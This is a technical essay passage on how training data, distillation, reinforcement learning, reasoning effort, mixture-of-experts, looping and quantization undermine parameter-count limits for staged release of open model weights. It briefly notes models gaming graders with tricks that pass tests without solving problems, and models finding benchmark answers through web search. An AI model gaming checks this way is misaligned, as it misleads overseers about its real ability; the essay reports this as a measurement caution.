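The formula includes the number of training tokens but not their content. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft tested how much the content matters. They trained models of 350 million parameters to write Python and scored them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model trained on ordinary code from the web stopped improving at about 12%, even after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained only on code that a filter classified as educational reached about 18% in less than half as many training steps. Adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised the score to 20%.

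Phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and machine-written textbooks and exercises. It solved 50.6% of the HumanEval coding problems. StarCoder, which is twelve times as large and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%.

Phi-1 may have done well because its training exercises resembled the test. Gunasekar and colleagues removed every exercise that looked similar to a HumanEval problem, more than 40% of the total, and the retrained model still beat StarCoder. But phi-1 specialized in short Python functions, while StarCoder had learned dozens of programming languages. The experiment is good evidence that better training text can replace size for one skill, but weak evidence about general ability.

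Models of nearly the same size can also score very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-9B a score of 32 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Alibaba's previous model of about that size, Qwen3 VL 8B, scored 17, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored 15. A policy based on parameter count would put all three in the same release stage. The gap comes from the whole recipe for building each model, and data is only part of it.

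Machine-written ("synthetic") text also changes how developers use compute. A developer can have a large model write many solutions to a problem, discard the wrong ones and train a small model on the rest. Erdil points out that this puts more compute into each training token without making the trained model bigger. The estimate 6ND covers only the training of the small model, so it leaves out the compute used to write and check the text.

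Developers now use synthetic data routinely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) mentions higher-quality synthetic programming data among the improvements in this successor to Inkling-Small. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, still far fewer than the original Inkling, and the company describes it as more capable "across the board" than both first-generation models.

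### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is the most direct way for a small model to acquire a large one's abilities. A developer trains the small model, the student, to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. Distillation methods differ in how much the student can learn from each token.

The simplest is to have the teacher write answers or worked solutions and to train the student on them as if they were ordinary text. If x is the next token in the teacher's text and p_S(x) is the probability the student gave it, the student's loss on that token is

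−ln p_S(x)

This method requires only the text that the teacher model generates. Anyone who can send requests to a hosted model can collect such text, although the developer's terms may forbid it.

A developer with fuller access can use the teacher's probabilities as well. The student then tries to match the probability p_T(v) that the teacher gives to every possible next token v, and its loss becomes

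−Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Text from the teacher shows only one of these words, so the student would have to see many continuations of the same passage to learn the proportions. The probabilities provide them immediately. A student that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. The lowest it can reach is 0.90, when its own probabilities equal the teacher's.

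In both methods the student usually trains on text it did not generate. When people use the model, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. A wrong step early in a calculation leads to a situation that a strong teacher seldom gets into, so the student has had little training in recovering from it.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt. The teacher then processes the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Each token gets the score

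ln p_T(x) − ln p_S(x)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.9, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token again. Where the two models give a token similar probabilities, the score is close to zero. The scores identify which steps in the student's attempt were bad, while checking the final answer would show only that something went wrong.

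Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation for Inkling-Small, with Inkling as the teacher. Computing a teacher's probabilities for any given text usually requires the teacher's weights, so a developer that publishes a large model's weights gives other developers a better way to train small models.

#### Does the need for a teacher rescue size?

Distillation requires a stronger model, which is often larger. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been distilled from larger models. One could conclude that small models only reproduce capabilities that large models reached first.

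Distilled models learn from larger teacher models, which is a reason to watch the largest models for new abilities. This doesn't help decide which weights are safe to publish, because the student runs without its teacher once training ends. Someone who downloads the student to misuse it doesn't need the larger model.

Distillation also undermines the reason for releasing the smallest model first. In 2019 OpenAI trained the 124M version of GPT-2 on web text, so publishing it revealed little of what the 1.5B version had learned. A developer today may use a large unreleased model to train a small one. Publishing the small model first may then give away much of the ability the developer meant to hold back.

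Inkling-Small has far less factual knowledge than its teacher, Inkling, but it went on to surpass Inkling in reasoning and programming. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this through further reinforcement learning and the other changes to the recipe.

### Practice and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The number of weights stays the same. Programming and mathematics suit this method well because software can run the code or check the answer.

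After distillation, Inkling-Small was trained for two more weeks on programming tasks. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small more extensively, on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. For many of them, the grader was an AI agent that assessed how the model approached the problem. Checking only whether the code passes its tests can reward a model for a trick that passes without solving the problem.

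Such practice may prepare models for popular benchmarks more than for real work. Artificial Analysis found a mild example of this on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Inkling-Small was rated 917 and Inkling 839, but they met almost the same share of the graders' detailed criteria (20% and 19%). The company attributed much of Inkling-Small's lead to better presentation.

Reinforcement learning has also taught models to reason in writing before they answer. They can try an approach, notice an error and start over, which means that a small model can make up for some of its weakness by working longer. OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 show the effect clearly because users can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI gives their exact sizes as 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 20.9 billion for gpt-oss-20b. These results, all without tools,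 are from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

| Test and model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, 20b | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2025, 120b | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025, 20b | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |

At the same effort setting, the larger model always scores higher. But on AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model at high effort beats the large one at medium by almost 12 points. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the small model at high effort scores slightly below the large one at medium. The person running the model chooses the setting, so a developer who tests at medium effort can underestimate the capability of the model it is about to release.

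Outside tests differ on whether gpt-oss-120b is better than gpt-oss-20b. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) found that the larger model consistently did worse. The models' answers averaged only about 200 tokens, which suggests that they did little reasoning, so the result may not apply at high reasoning effort. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that both models did better at high effort than at medium. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b also beat MiniMax M2, a model with 230 billion parameters.

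Longer reasoning takes more computation. Thinking Machines Lab estimates the computation for an answer as 2 × active parameters × tokens written, where active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 260 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index. The largest Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token, wrote 86 million. By that estimate, the 9B model did about 1.6 times as much computation as the model 44 times its size, though it needed less memory, which matters to someone with a laptop.

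Inkling-Small, by contrast, kept up with Inkling without writing more. It wrote about 24,000 tokens per task on the index, and Inkling wrote about 25,000. Because Inkling-Small had fewer than a third as many active parameters, it did less than a third of the computation.

A model can also do more computation without writing more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion parameters that passes each token through its middle layers three times. To study the effect, the company built a research model with an adjustable number of passes. The length of task this model could handle without writing out its reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. The weights were the same in both cases, so parameter count could not have predicted the difference. Extra passes did not improve the model's knowledge of facts.

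### A 9B model against a 120B model

Qwen3.5-9B became known in March 2026 for beating OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 13 times as many parameters. Its reported lead on GPQA Diamond varies. VentureBeat reported 81.7% for Qwen3.5-9B and 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, a lead of 1.6 points, or about three questions. Some other articles gave gpt-oss-120b 71.5%, which would put Qwen3.5-9B more than ten points ahead.

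The 71.5% score is for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller model. The two models' scores are next to each other in Qwen's table and in OpenAI's chart, so somebody probably read the wrong column. Both scores are for high effort, so the effort setting did not cause the mistake.

A different setting could have produced a similar gap, however. If gpt-oss-120b ran at medium effort, its default, Qwen3.5-9B would lead by 8.6 points, and at low effort it would lead by 14.6. All three scores are correct, but only the high-effort one shows how close the models are when both reason at length. Qwen used that score in its table, and it gives the fairest comparison of the three.

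The test matters too. Qwen's table has scores for both models on 22 language tests, and the 9B model leads on 14 of them. It does well on long documents and on questions in many languages. In programming and competition mathematics it falls clearly behind:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 82.5 | 80.8 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 63.0 | 50.7 |
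| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| OJBench (programming contests) | 29.2 | 41.5 |

If the risk were help with writing attack software, the programming scores would matter more than the science score, and gpt-oss-120b would be the greater concern. The two models are about equal for a risk that depends on answering science questions.

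Another concern is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, which is more likely for newer models. Mathematics contests allow a rough check because a model can't have been trained on problems from a contest held after its release. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and it scored 90.0% on both the February 2025 and the November 2025 contests, so memorization probably doesn't explain much of its February score. Qwen3.5-9B also scored about the same on both (83.2% and 82.9%), but it came out after the November contest, so its training data could have included both sets of problems.

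Models can also find answers during a test. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company gave a zero to any attempt on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in which the model came across the solution through a web search. Comparisons between models are unreliable if only one developer takes this precaution. In a review of Inkling's results, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warned that small gaps between scores from different test setups are hard to interpret. His warning applies to a 1.6-point lead on GPQA, but hardly to a 17-point gap on LiveCodeBench.

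Comparisons within one company's line of models avoid some of these problems. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, while its predecessor, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion and uses 22 billion. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reports that the newer model outperforms the older one, and credits architecture, data quality and reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro the lead is narrow, 85.3 to 84.4 in the scores that *Qwen 3.5 Medium Series* reproduces. Even a tie would be a problem for a size limit, since the newer model has less than a sixth as many parameters.

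The result for Qwen3.5-9B is less dramatic in one respect than its fame suggests, because the model uses more parameters per token than OpenAI's model does. Qwen3.5-9B is a dense model, so it uses all 9 billion of its parameters on every token, while OpenAI's model uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion.

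## Which parameters to count

A release rule based on parameter count has to specify which parameters to count. For example, a rule to publish every model under 10 billion parameters first would include Qwen3.5-9B whether it counted total parameters or only those used per token, but it would include gpt-oss-120b only if it counted those used per token. Newer designs have added more ways to count.

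### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router. The router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. The next layer repeats this process with its own router and experts.

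According to Raschka, 64 of Inkling's 66 layers each have 256 experts for the router to choose from and 2 shared experts that process every token. The router picks 6, so a token goes through 8 of the 258 experts in each of these layers, or 3.1%. Other parts of the model run for every token, which raises the active share to 4.2% of all parameters. If the experts are all the same size, they contain about 964 billion of Inkling's 975 billion parameters, and the rest of the model contains about 11 billion.

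The next token may need different experts, so a computer running the model normally keeps all of them in memory. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory the weights take up, and active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. The two can be far apart, as these figures from Raschka and Thinking Machines Lab show:

| Model | Total | Active | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
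| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 32B | 31 |
| Inkling | 975B | 41B | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B | 40B | 19 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | 35 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 124.5B | 12B | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 27B | 27B | 1 |

Kimi K2.5 has more total parameters than Inkling or GLM-5.2 but fewer active ones. Under a limit of 20 billion active parameters, a developer could release Inkling 2 Small before Qwen3.8-27B, even though Inkling 2 Small has 22 times as many total parameters. A model's name may not indicate its size either, since Inkling 2 Small falls in Artificial Analysis's "large" class, which starts at 150 billion total parameters.

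Even the total can be unclear. Raschka's figure for GLM-5.2 is 744 billion, but the model card for GLM-5.3, which has the same base model, gives 753 billion. For small models, the total depends heavily on whether it includes embeddings, the table that converts each token into the list of numbers the model works with. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* lists 2,516,756,480 parameters, or 1,981,982,720 without embeddings, so whether the model falls under a two-billion limit depends on whether embeddings count.

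Sometimes neither total nor active parameter count ranks models correctly by capability. In December 2026 the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.77 billion per token. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026) gives it 11 on the Intelligence Index, against 6 for Muse Glimmer, a dense model from Meta that uses all 30 billion of its parameters for every token.

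### Using the same weights several times

A looped model passes each token through the same layers more than once, which adds computation but no weights. If M is the whole stack of layers and x is the input, an ordinary model computes M(x), and a model with four passes computes M(M(M(M(x)))).

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other 2.6 billion in 48 layers, and both make four passes. They compared the larger one with ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters, all before post-training:

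| Test | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 90.85 | 62.30 | 83.20 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 80.46 | 77.65 | 78.41 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.60 | 76.63 | 72.14 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 78.70 | 84.80 | 46.30 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 66.40 | 66.10 | 72.44 |

Ouro 2.6B beat Gemma 3 12B on nine of the 12 tests and Qwen3 8B on six. This is less surprising given that, with four passes, a 2.6B model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Ouro therefore matched models that need about as much computation to run. The last stage of its training included many worked questions and answers, which may also explain some of its lead in mathematics.

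Zhu and colleagues used experiments on much smaller models to separate the effect of looping from the effect of data. In the first, they trained models of 1 million to 40 million parameters to memorize made-up biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a birth date, university, employer and other details. They then used the models' predictions to calculate how much information each model had stored. Models with one pass and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not increase how much a model could memorize.

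The second experiment tested whether models could combine things they knew. They had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a two-layer model got 7.5% right with one pass and 78.0% with six. An ordinary model with 12 different layers, which does the same amount of computation as the six passes, got 34.8%. Looping helped the models use knowledge but not store it, at least for small models on artificial tasks.

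The person running a looped model may be able to change the number of passes. Zhu and colleagues did this with a version of Ouro 1.4B that they had trained to reason in writing. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the same 1.4 billion weights scored 2.2% with one pass, 59.7% with two, 71.6% with four and 66.8% with eight. The one-pass score exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the training was designed for four passes. Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 56.4%.

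Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, combines looping with a mixture of experts, and so has at least three sizes. It has 26.4 billion parameters in total, which Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) calls the "physical" total. Each token uses 3.4 billion different weights. Half of the 24 layers run three times, and counting each repeated use brings the figure to 5.4 billion. (The two extra passes add 2 billion, so the looped layers use about 1 billion weights per pass.)

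Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives the model a score of 20, level with Qwen3.8-27B. The two models are almost the same total size, but Inkling 2 Mini has a fifth as many active parameters, even counting repeats. Because Artificial Analysis counts repeats, Inkling 2 Mini falls outside the category of open-weight models with under 4 billion active parameters, which MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B led in December. It would have qualified if repeats were excluded.

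Ouro did worse when it ran for many more passes than in training, but this may not be true of every looped model. Thinking Machines Lab's research model with adjustable passes kept improving on a test of step-by-step reasoning up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. Someone who downloads such a model could make it more capable at some tasks by running more passes, without changing its weights.

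### Storing each weight in fewer bits

A computer can store each weight more or less precisely. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to a format with fewer bits, which saves memory and leaves the parameter count unchanged. The memory for N weights at b bits each is

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

Inkling's 975 billion parameters take up 1,950 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each, 975 GB at 8 bits and about 488 GB at 4 bits. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists a 16-bit version and one in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA.

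The actual 4-bit file is larger, about 592 GB according to NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4*. NVFP4 divides the weights into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale factor for each block, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the estimate to 548 GB. The rest probably comes from layers that the developers kept at higher precision. NVIDIA's instructions call for eight of its B200 chips, which together have roughly 1,500 GB of memory, too little for the 16-bit version.

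Rounding loses more information for some weights than for others. Apart from the sign, an NVFP4 weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times its block's scale factor. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. The usual method maps this weight to 6, so the scale factor is 0.02 and the next largest available value is 0.08. A weight of 0.10 is midway between 0.08 and 0.12, so rounding changes it by 0.02, a fifth of its value.

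*Four Over Six* (2025) reduces this error by mapping the largest weight in some blocks to 4 instead. In the example, the scale factor becomes 0.03, the available values on either side of the 0.10 weight become 0.09 and 0.12, and the error on that weight falls to 0.01. The error on other weights in the block may increase, so the method selects one of the two scales for each block.

Errors in individual weights don't directly show how much worse a model performs, because many cancel out and further training can compensate for others. But 4-bit training needs special care. *Four Over Six* lists several remedies that developers use, such as keeping some layers at high precision or switching to high precision near the end of training, but warns that too many of them would make 4-bit training slower than 8-bit training, which is more accurate. A developer who publishes a quantized model should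 therefore test that version, since results for the 16-bit version may not carry over exactly.

Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights directly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, so training could adjust to the rounding. The model needs about 20 GB of memory, and the company's researchers ran it offline on a laptop with 48 GB. At 16 bits, its weights alone would take 53 GB. Anyone can quantize published weights, so a developer cannot rely on a model's original file size to limit who runs it.

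### One set of weights, many scores

A model's performance also depends on how long it reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, scored differently at low, medium and high effort. Developers can train a single set of weights to work at different effort levels. Raschka explains that a message to Inkling sets its effort level, and that Thinking Machines Lab penalized each token during training, with a higher penalty favoring shorter answers.

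The benefit of more reasoning varies widely. In late November 2026, Inkling scored 11 on Artificial Analysis' index at its default "high" setting and 12 at "xhigh", where it wrote about twice as many tokens. (The company had revised the index since July, when Inkling scored 41.) Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* shows a much larger effect for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which scored 26 with reasoning and 18 without. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a thousandth as many parameters, scored 9 with reasoning. Turning off reasoning lowered MiMo's score by 8 points, almost as much as its remaining 9-point lead over MiniCPM5-1B.

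In the notation used for GPT-2, f(N, R) was the capability of a model with N parameters and training recipe R. For these models it needs another variable, e, for the settings that a user chooses, including reasoning effort and the number of passes. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should care about the highest value a misuser could reach:

max over e of f(N, R, e)

The highest setting does not always give this maximum, since Ouro did worse with eight passes than with four. A developer has to test several settings, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it ran Inkling-Small at effort levels from "minimal" to "xhigh".

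### What each count is good for

Whether a model fits on a given machine depends on its total parameters multiplied by the bits per weight, plus working memory, which can be substantial. A model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and a looped model may need a separate set for each pass. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last pass's results while Ouro generated text cut this memory to a quarter and barely changed its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (78.85% against 78.92%).

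The computation needed to run a model depends on its active parameters, counting repeats, multiplied by the number of tokens. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens per task than Qwen3.8-27B but used well under half as much computation in total, because each token took much less. Total parameters are a poor guide to computation. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that MiniCPM5-2B, a dense model, has the advantage of taking up little memory but doesn't save computation in the same way. It uses nearly as many parameters per token as MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which has about six times as many in total.

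For stored knowledge, the relevant count is the number of different weights, since Ouro's extra passes added no room for facts.

A developer or regulator could make clear which models a limit covers by defining the count, for example as every distinct weight counted once, including embeddings, regardless of precision. But the limit would still put MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B in an earlier stage than the weaker Muse Glimmer, and it would not account for passes or reasoning effort. Other definitions would be easier to get around. A developer could stay under a limit on active parameters by adding experts and using only a few of them for each token, or under a limit on file size by quantizing.

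Memory requirements affect risk in one way, by determining how many people can run a model on hardware they already own. A dangerous model that fits on a laptop therefore needs more care, but a rule that releases the smallest models first would give it less. Thinking Machines Lab staged the release of Inkling 2 Small by access rather than size. It first offered the model as a hosted service with closed weights, and planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

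## Capability density: how fast a size limit goes out of date

Defining which parameters to count makes a size limit clear, but the models under the limit keep improving. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast they improve by comparing models of different sizes and release dates with a single set of reference models.

### Effective parameter size

Let f(N) be the benchmark score of a reference model with N parameters. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score S, which is f⁻¹(S). Its capability density, ρ, is that number divided by the parameters it actually has:

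ρ = f⁻¹(S) / N

The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a density of about 3, so it scores about as well as a reference model with 27 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 1, released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1. At that density, a model with 7 billion parameters scores no better than a reference model with 700 million.

When two models have the same score, f⁻¹(S) is the same for both, so the ratio of their densities depends only on their sizes. In February 2024, MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral 7B, a model from four months earlier, with about 35% as many parameters. Its density was therefore nearly three times as high, regardless of the reference models. Comparing models with different scores requires an estimate of f.

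### From size to loss, and from loss to score

Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They used the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, one of their team's models. Because models this small mostly guess at benchmark questions, their scores show little about the effect of size. Their loss is more informative, so the team estimated f in two steps.

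The first step relates size to loss. The model reads a benchmark question, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the correct answer, including worked reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for the purpose. The formula resembles DeepMind's, without the constant for unavoidable loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

The second step relates loss to score. For this, the team used better-trained MiniCPM models, which do score above chance, and fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

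S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − L₀))) + d

Here d is the score from guessing, c + d is the highest possible score, and L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve. The constant γ sets the curve's steepness and is negative, so a lower loss gives a higher score. On a four-option test with d = 0.25 and c = 0.75, a model whose loss equals L₀ scores 62.5%.

To find a model's effective size, one runs both steps backward. The sigmoid converts the score into a loss, and the first formula converts the loss into a size. That formula also contains the number of training tokens, which Xiao and colleagues fixed at D₀ = 1 trillion:

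f⁻¹(S) = (a / (L − b/D₀^β))^(1/α)

The sigmoid from loss to score, fitted to models with under 4 billion parameters, predicted the scores of two much larger models well. The step from size to loss has less support. The largest reference model was trained on about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion that the formula assumes, and an effective size of 27 billion parameters is more than 30 times that model's size.

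### A doubling every three to four months

The team calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models, meaning models before post-training. They used five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), BBH (reasoning), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). They then fitted a line to the highest density that any model had reached by each date:

ln ρ_max = At + B

where t is the number of days since Llama 1's release. If the logarithm rises in a straight line, density doubles at a fixed interval of ln 2 / A. The paper gives A as 0.0073 in one place, which means 95 days, and as about 0.007 in another, with a headline doubling time of 3.3 months.

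The line accounts for more than 90% of the variation, which is partly to be expected because a running record can only go up. But the rate changed little when the team added models. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

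Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in capability density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which it cleaned more carefully. Growth sped up after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the doubling time measured on MMLU alone fell from about 144 days to 95. The team credits this to greater investment and to good small open models that researchers with little hardware could build on.

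### How long a limit lasts

If density doubles every T months, a limit of N parameters will, after t months, admit models as capable as the best ones with N × 2^(t/T) parameters at the start. For a limit of 10 billion and a doubling time of 3.5 months, this gives:

| Time since the limit was set | Size that the same capability took at the start | Limit that would keep its original effect |
|---|---|---|
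| 0 | 10B | 10B |
| 6 months | 33B | 3.0B |
| 12 months | 108B | 0.93B |
| 24 months | 1,160B | 0.086B |

A lower limit lasts longer, but not by much. To exclude a capability that now takes M parameters, a limit of N parameters works for

T × log₂(M/N) months

If the capability now takes 100 billion parameters, a 10-billion limit works for just under a year. Cutting the limit to 5 billion adds only 3.5 months and also holds back every harmless model between 5 and 10 billion.

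The largest GPT-2 model, for example, had 12.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is about 3.7 doublings. At 3.5 months per doubling, a new 124M model would match the original 1.5B model in under 13 months. By the end of OpenAI's nine-month schedule, a new model with about 250 million parameters could do the same.

Xiao and colleagues measured the trend from 2023 onward, on tests where most earlier open models could not get meaningful scores, so it does not describe 2019. At the slower rate they found for the years before ChatGPT, the same 3.7 doublings would take about 17 months.

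### The reference models can run out

The formula for effective size has a weakness that grows as developers train on more text. The term b/D₀^β is the part of a reference model's loss that comes from training on only a trillion tokens, and making the model larger doesn't reduce it. As another model's loss L gets close to that value, the denominator approaches zero and the effective size grows without limit. If L falls below b/D₀^β, no reference model of any size can match that loss, so the density is undefined.

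DeepMind's loss formula, with the corrected constants from 2024, shows how large the effect can be. (Xiao and colleagues' constants are different, so these are not their densities.) In that formula, the loss from having only a trillion tokens is 0.085. Suppose a developer uses one recipe and 15 trillion tokens to train models of three sizes:

| Actual size | Avoidable loss | Avoidable loss minus 0.085 | Effective size | Density |
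|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.205 | 0.120 | 23B | 2.9 |
| 70B | 0.113 | 0.028 | 1,500B | 21 |
| 405B | 0.076 | −0.009 | none | none |

The three models differ only in size, yet their densities are far apart. This is evidence against the hypothesis behind the measure, which Tsinghua University describes as saying that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density whatever their size. In Xiao and colleagues' fit, Llama 3.1 405B has a lower density than the best small models, so it was not near the point where the formula breaks down. Assuming more tokens for the reference models would move that point but not remove it.

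This makes the exact rate doubtful, but the progress is real. The extra text does make small models more capable, and comparing a matched pair such as MiniCPM and Mistral shows a fall in size without relying on the formula.

### Which tests and which models

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-9B matched gpt-oss-120b, a model 13 times its size released seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time for capability density of less than two months. Progress was slower in programming, where Qwen3.5-9B remained behind. Recall of facts does not follow the trend at all closely.

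Small models may also look better on tests than in use. The research group Epoch AI compared the best models overall with those that fit on a single high-end gaming chip, which in practice meant up to about 33 billion parameters. In data up to August 2025, the small models matched the best overall models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag may be longer because developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

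Developers can optimize models for human judgments, but less easily than for a fixed set of questions. Epoch AI's data include ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemma 2 27B scored 1,286 there, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,275. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, so Gemma 2, which came out a year later, was 67 times smaller. This implies a doubling time of two months, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and starting from an unusually large model exaggerates the rate.

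The trend describes the best model at each date, and most models fall below it. A general size limit should be based on the best model, because one very capable model under the limit is enough to defeat its purpose. However, the limit then applies equally to weaker models of the same size. For a developer planning its own releases, the density of its own models matters more than the highest density achieved so far.

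#### Shrinking a model usually lowers its density

Compressing a model doesn't always raise its density. Xiao and colleagues checked five compressed models from the Llama and Gemma families, made by distillation or by pruning, which removes the weights that seem least important. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than the larger model it came from. The team suspects that developers didn't train the others for long enough after compressing them.

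So someone who halves the size of a published model should expect to lose more than half of its effective size. Distillation can still be useful, though, because a distilled 3B model can have a lower density than its 8B teacher, which is the comparison made here, and still be better than a 3B model trained without a teacher. Inkling-Small, which was only partly produced by distillation, did far better than these examples.

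### Measuring the same progress in training compute

Other researchers have estimated how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed capability. They usually measure compute because adding it is the main way developers have made models more capable, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). They then count improvements in algorithms and data as reductions in the compute needed.

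The size and training compute needed to reach a given capability can change by different amounts. A 35-billion-parameter model that matches Chinchilla by training on more text has twice Chinchilla's density, but takes about 30% more compute to train. A mixture of experts can reduce training compute more than it reduces total parameter count. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but its total parameter count was lower only by a factor of 2.4.

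#### Slower estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. The estimate covers only the initial training on text, so it excludes gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

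Adjusted prices also suggest a moderate rate of progress. Xiao and colleagues note that the cheapest GPT-3.5-level model cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop in 20 months. But newer models often write more tokens per answer, so the price per token can overstate the savings. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they restricted the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the factor was about 3 a year.

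#### Faster estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k says how much capability rises with compute, and b describes the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, because Meta used a single recipe within each generation, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

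e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

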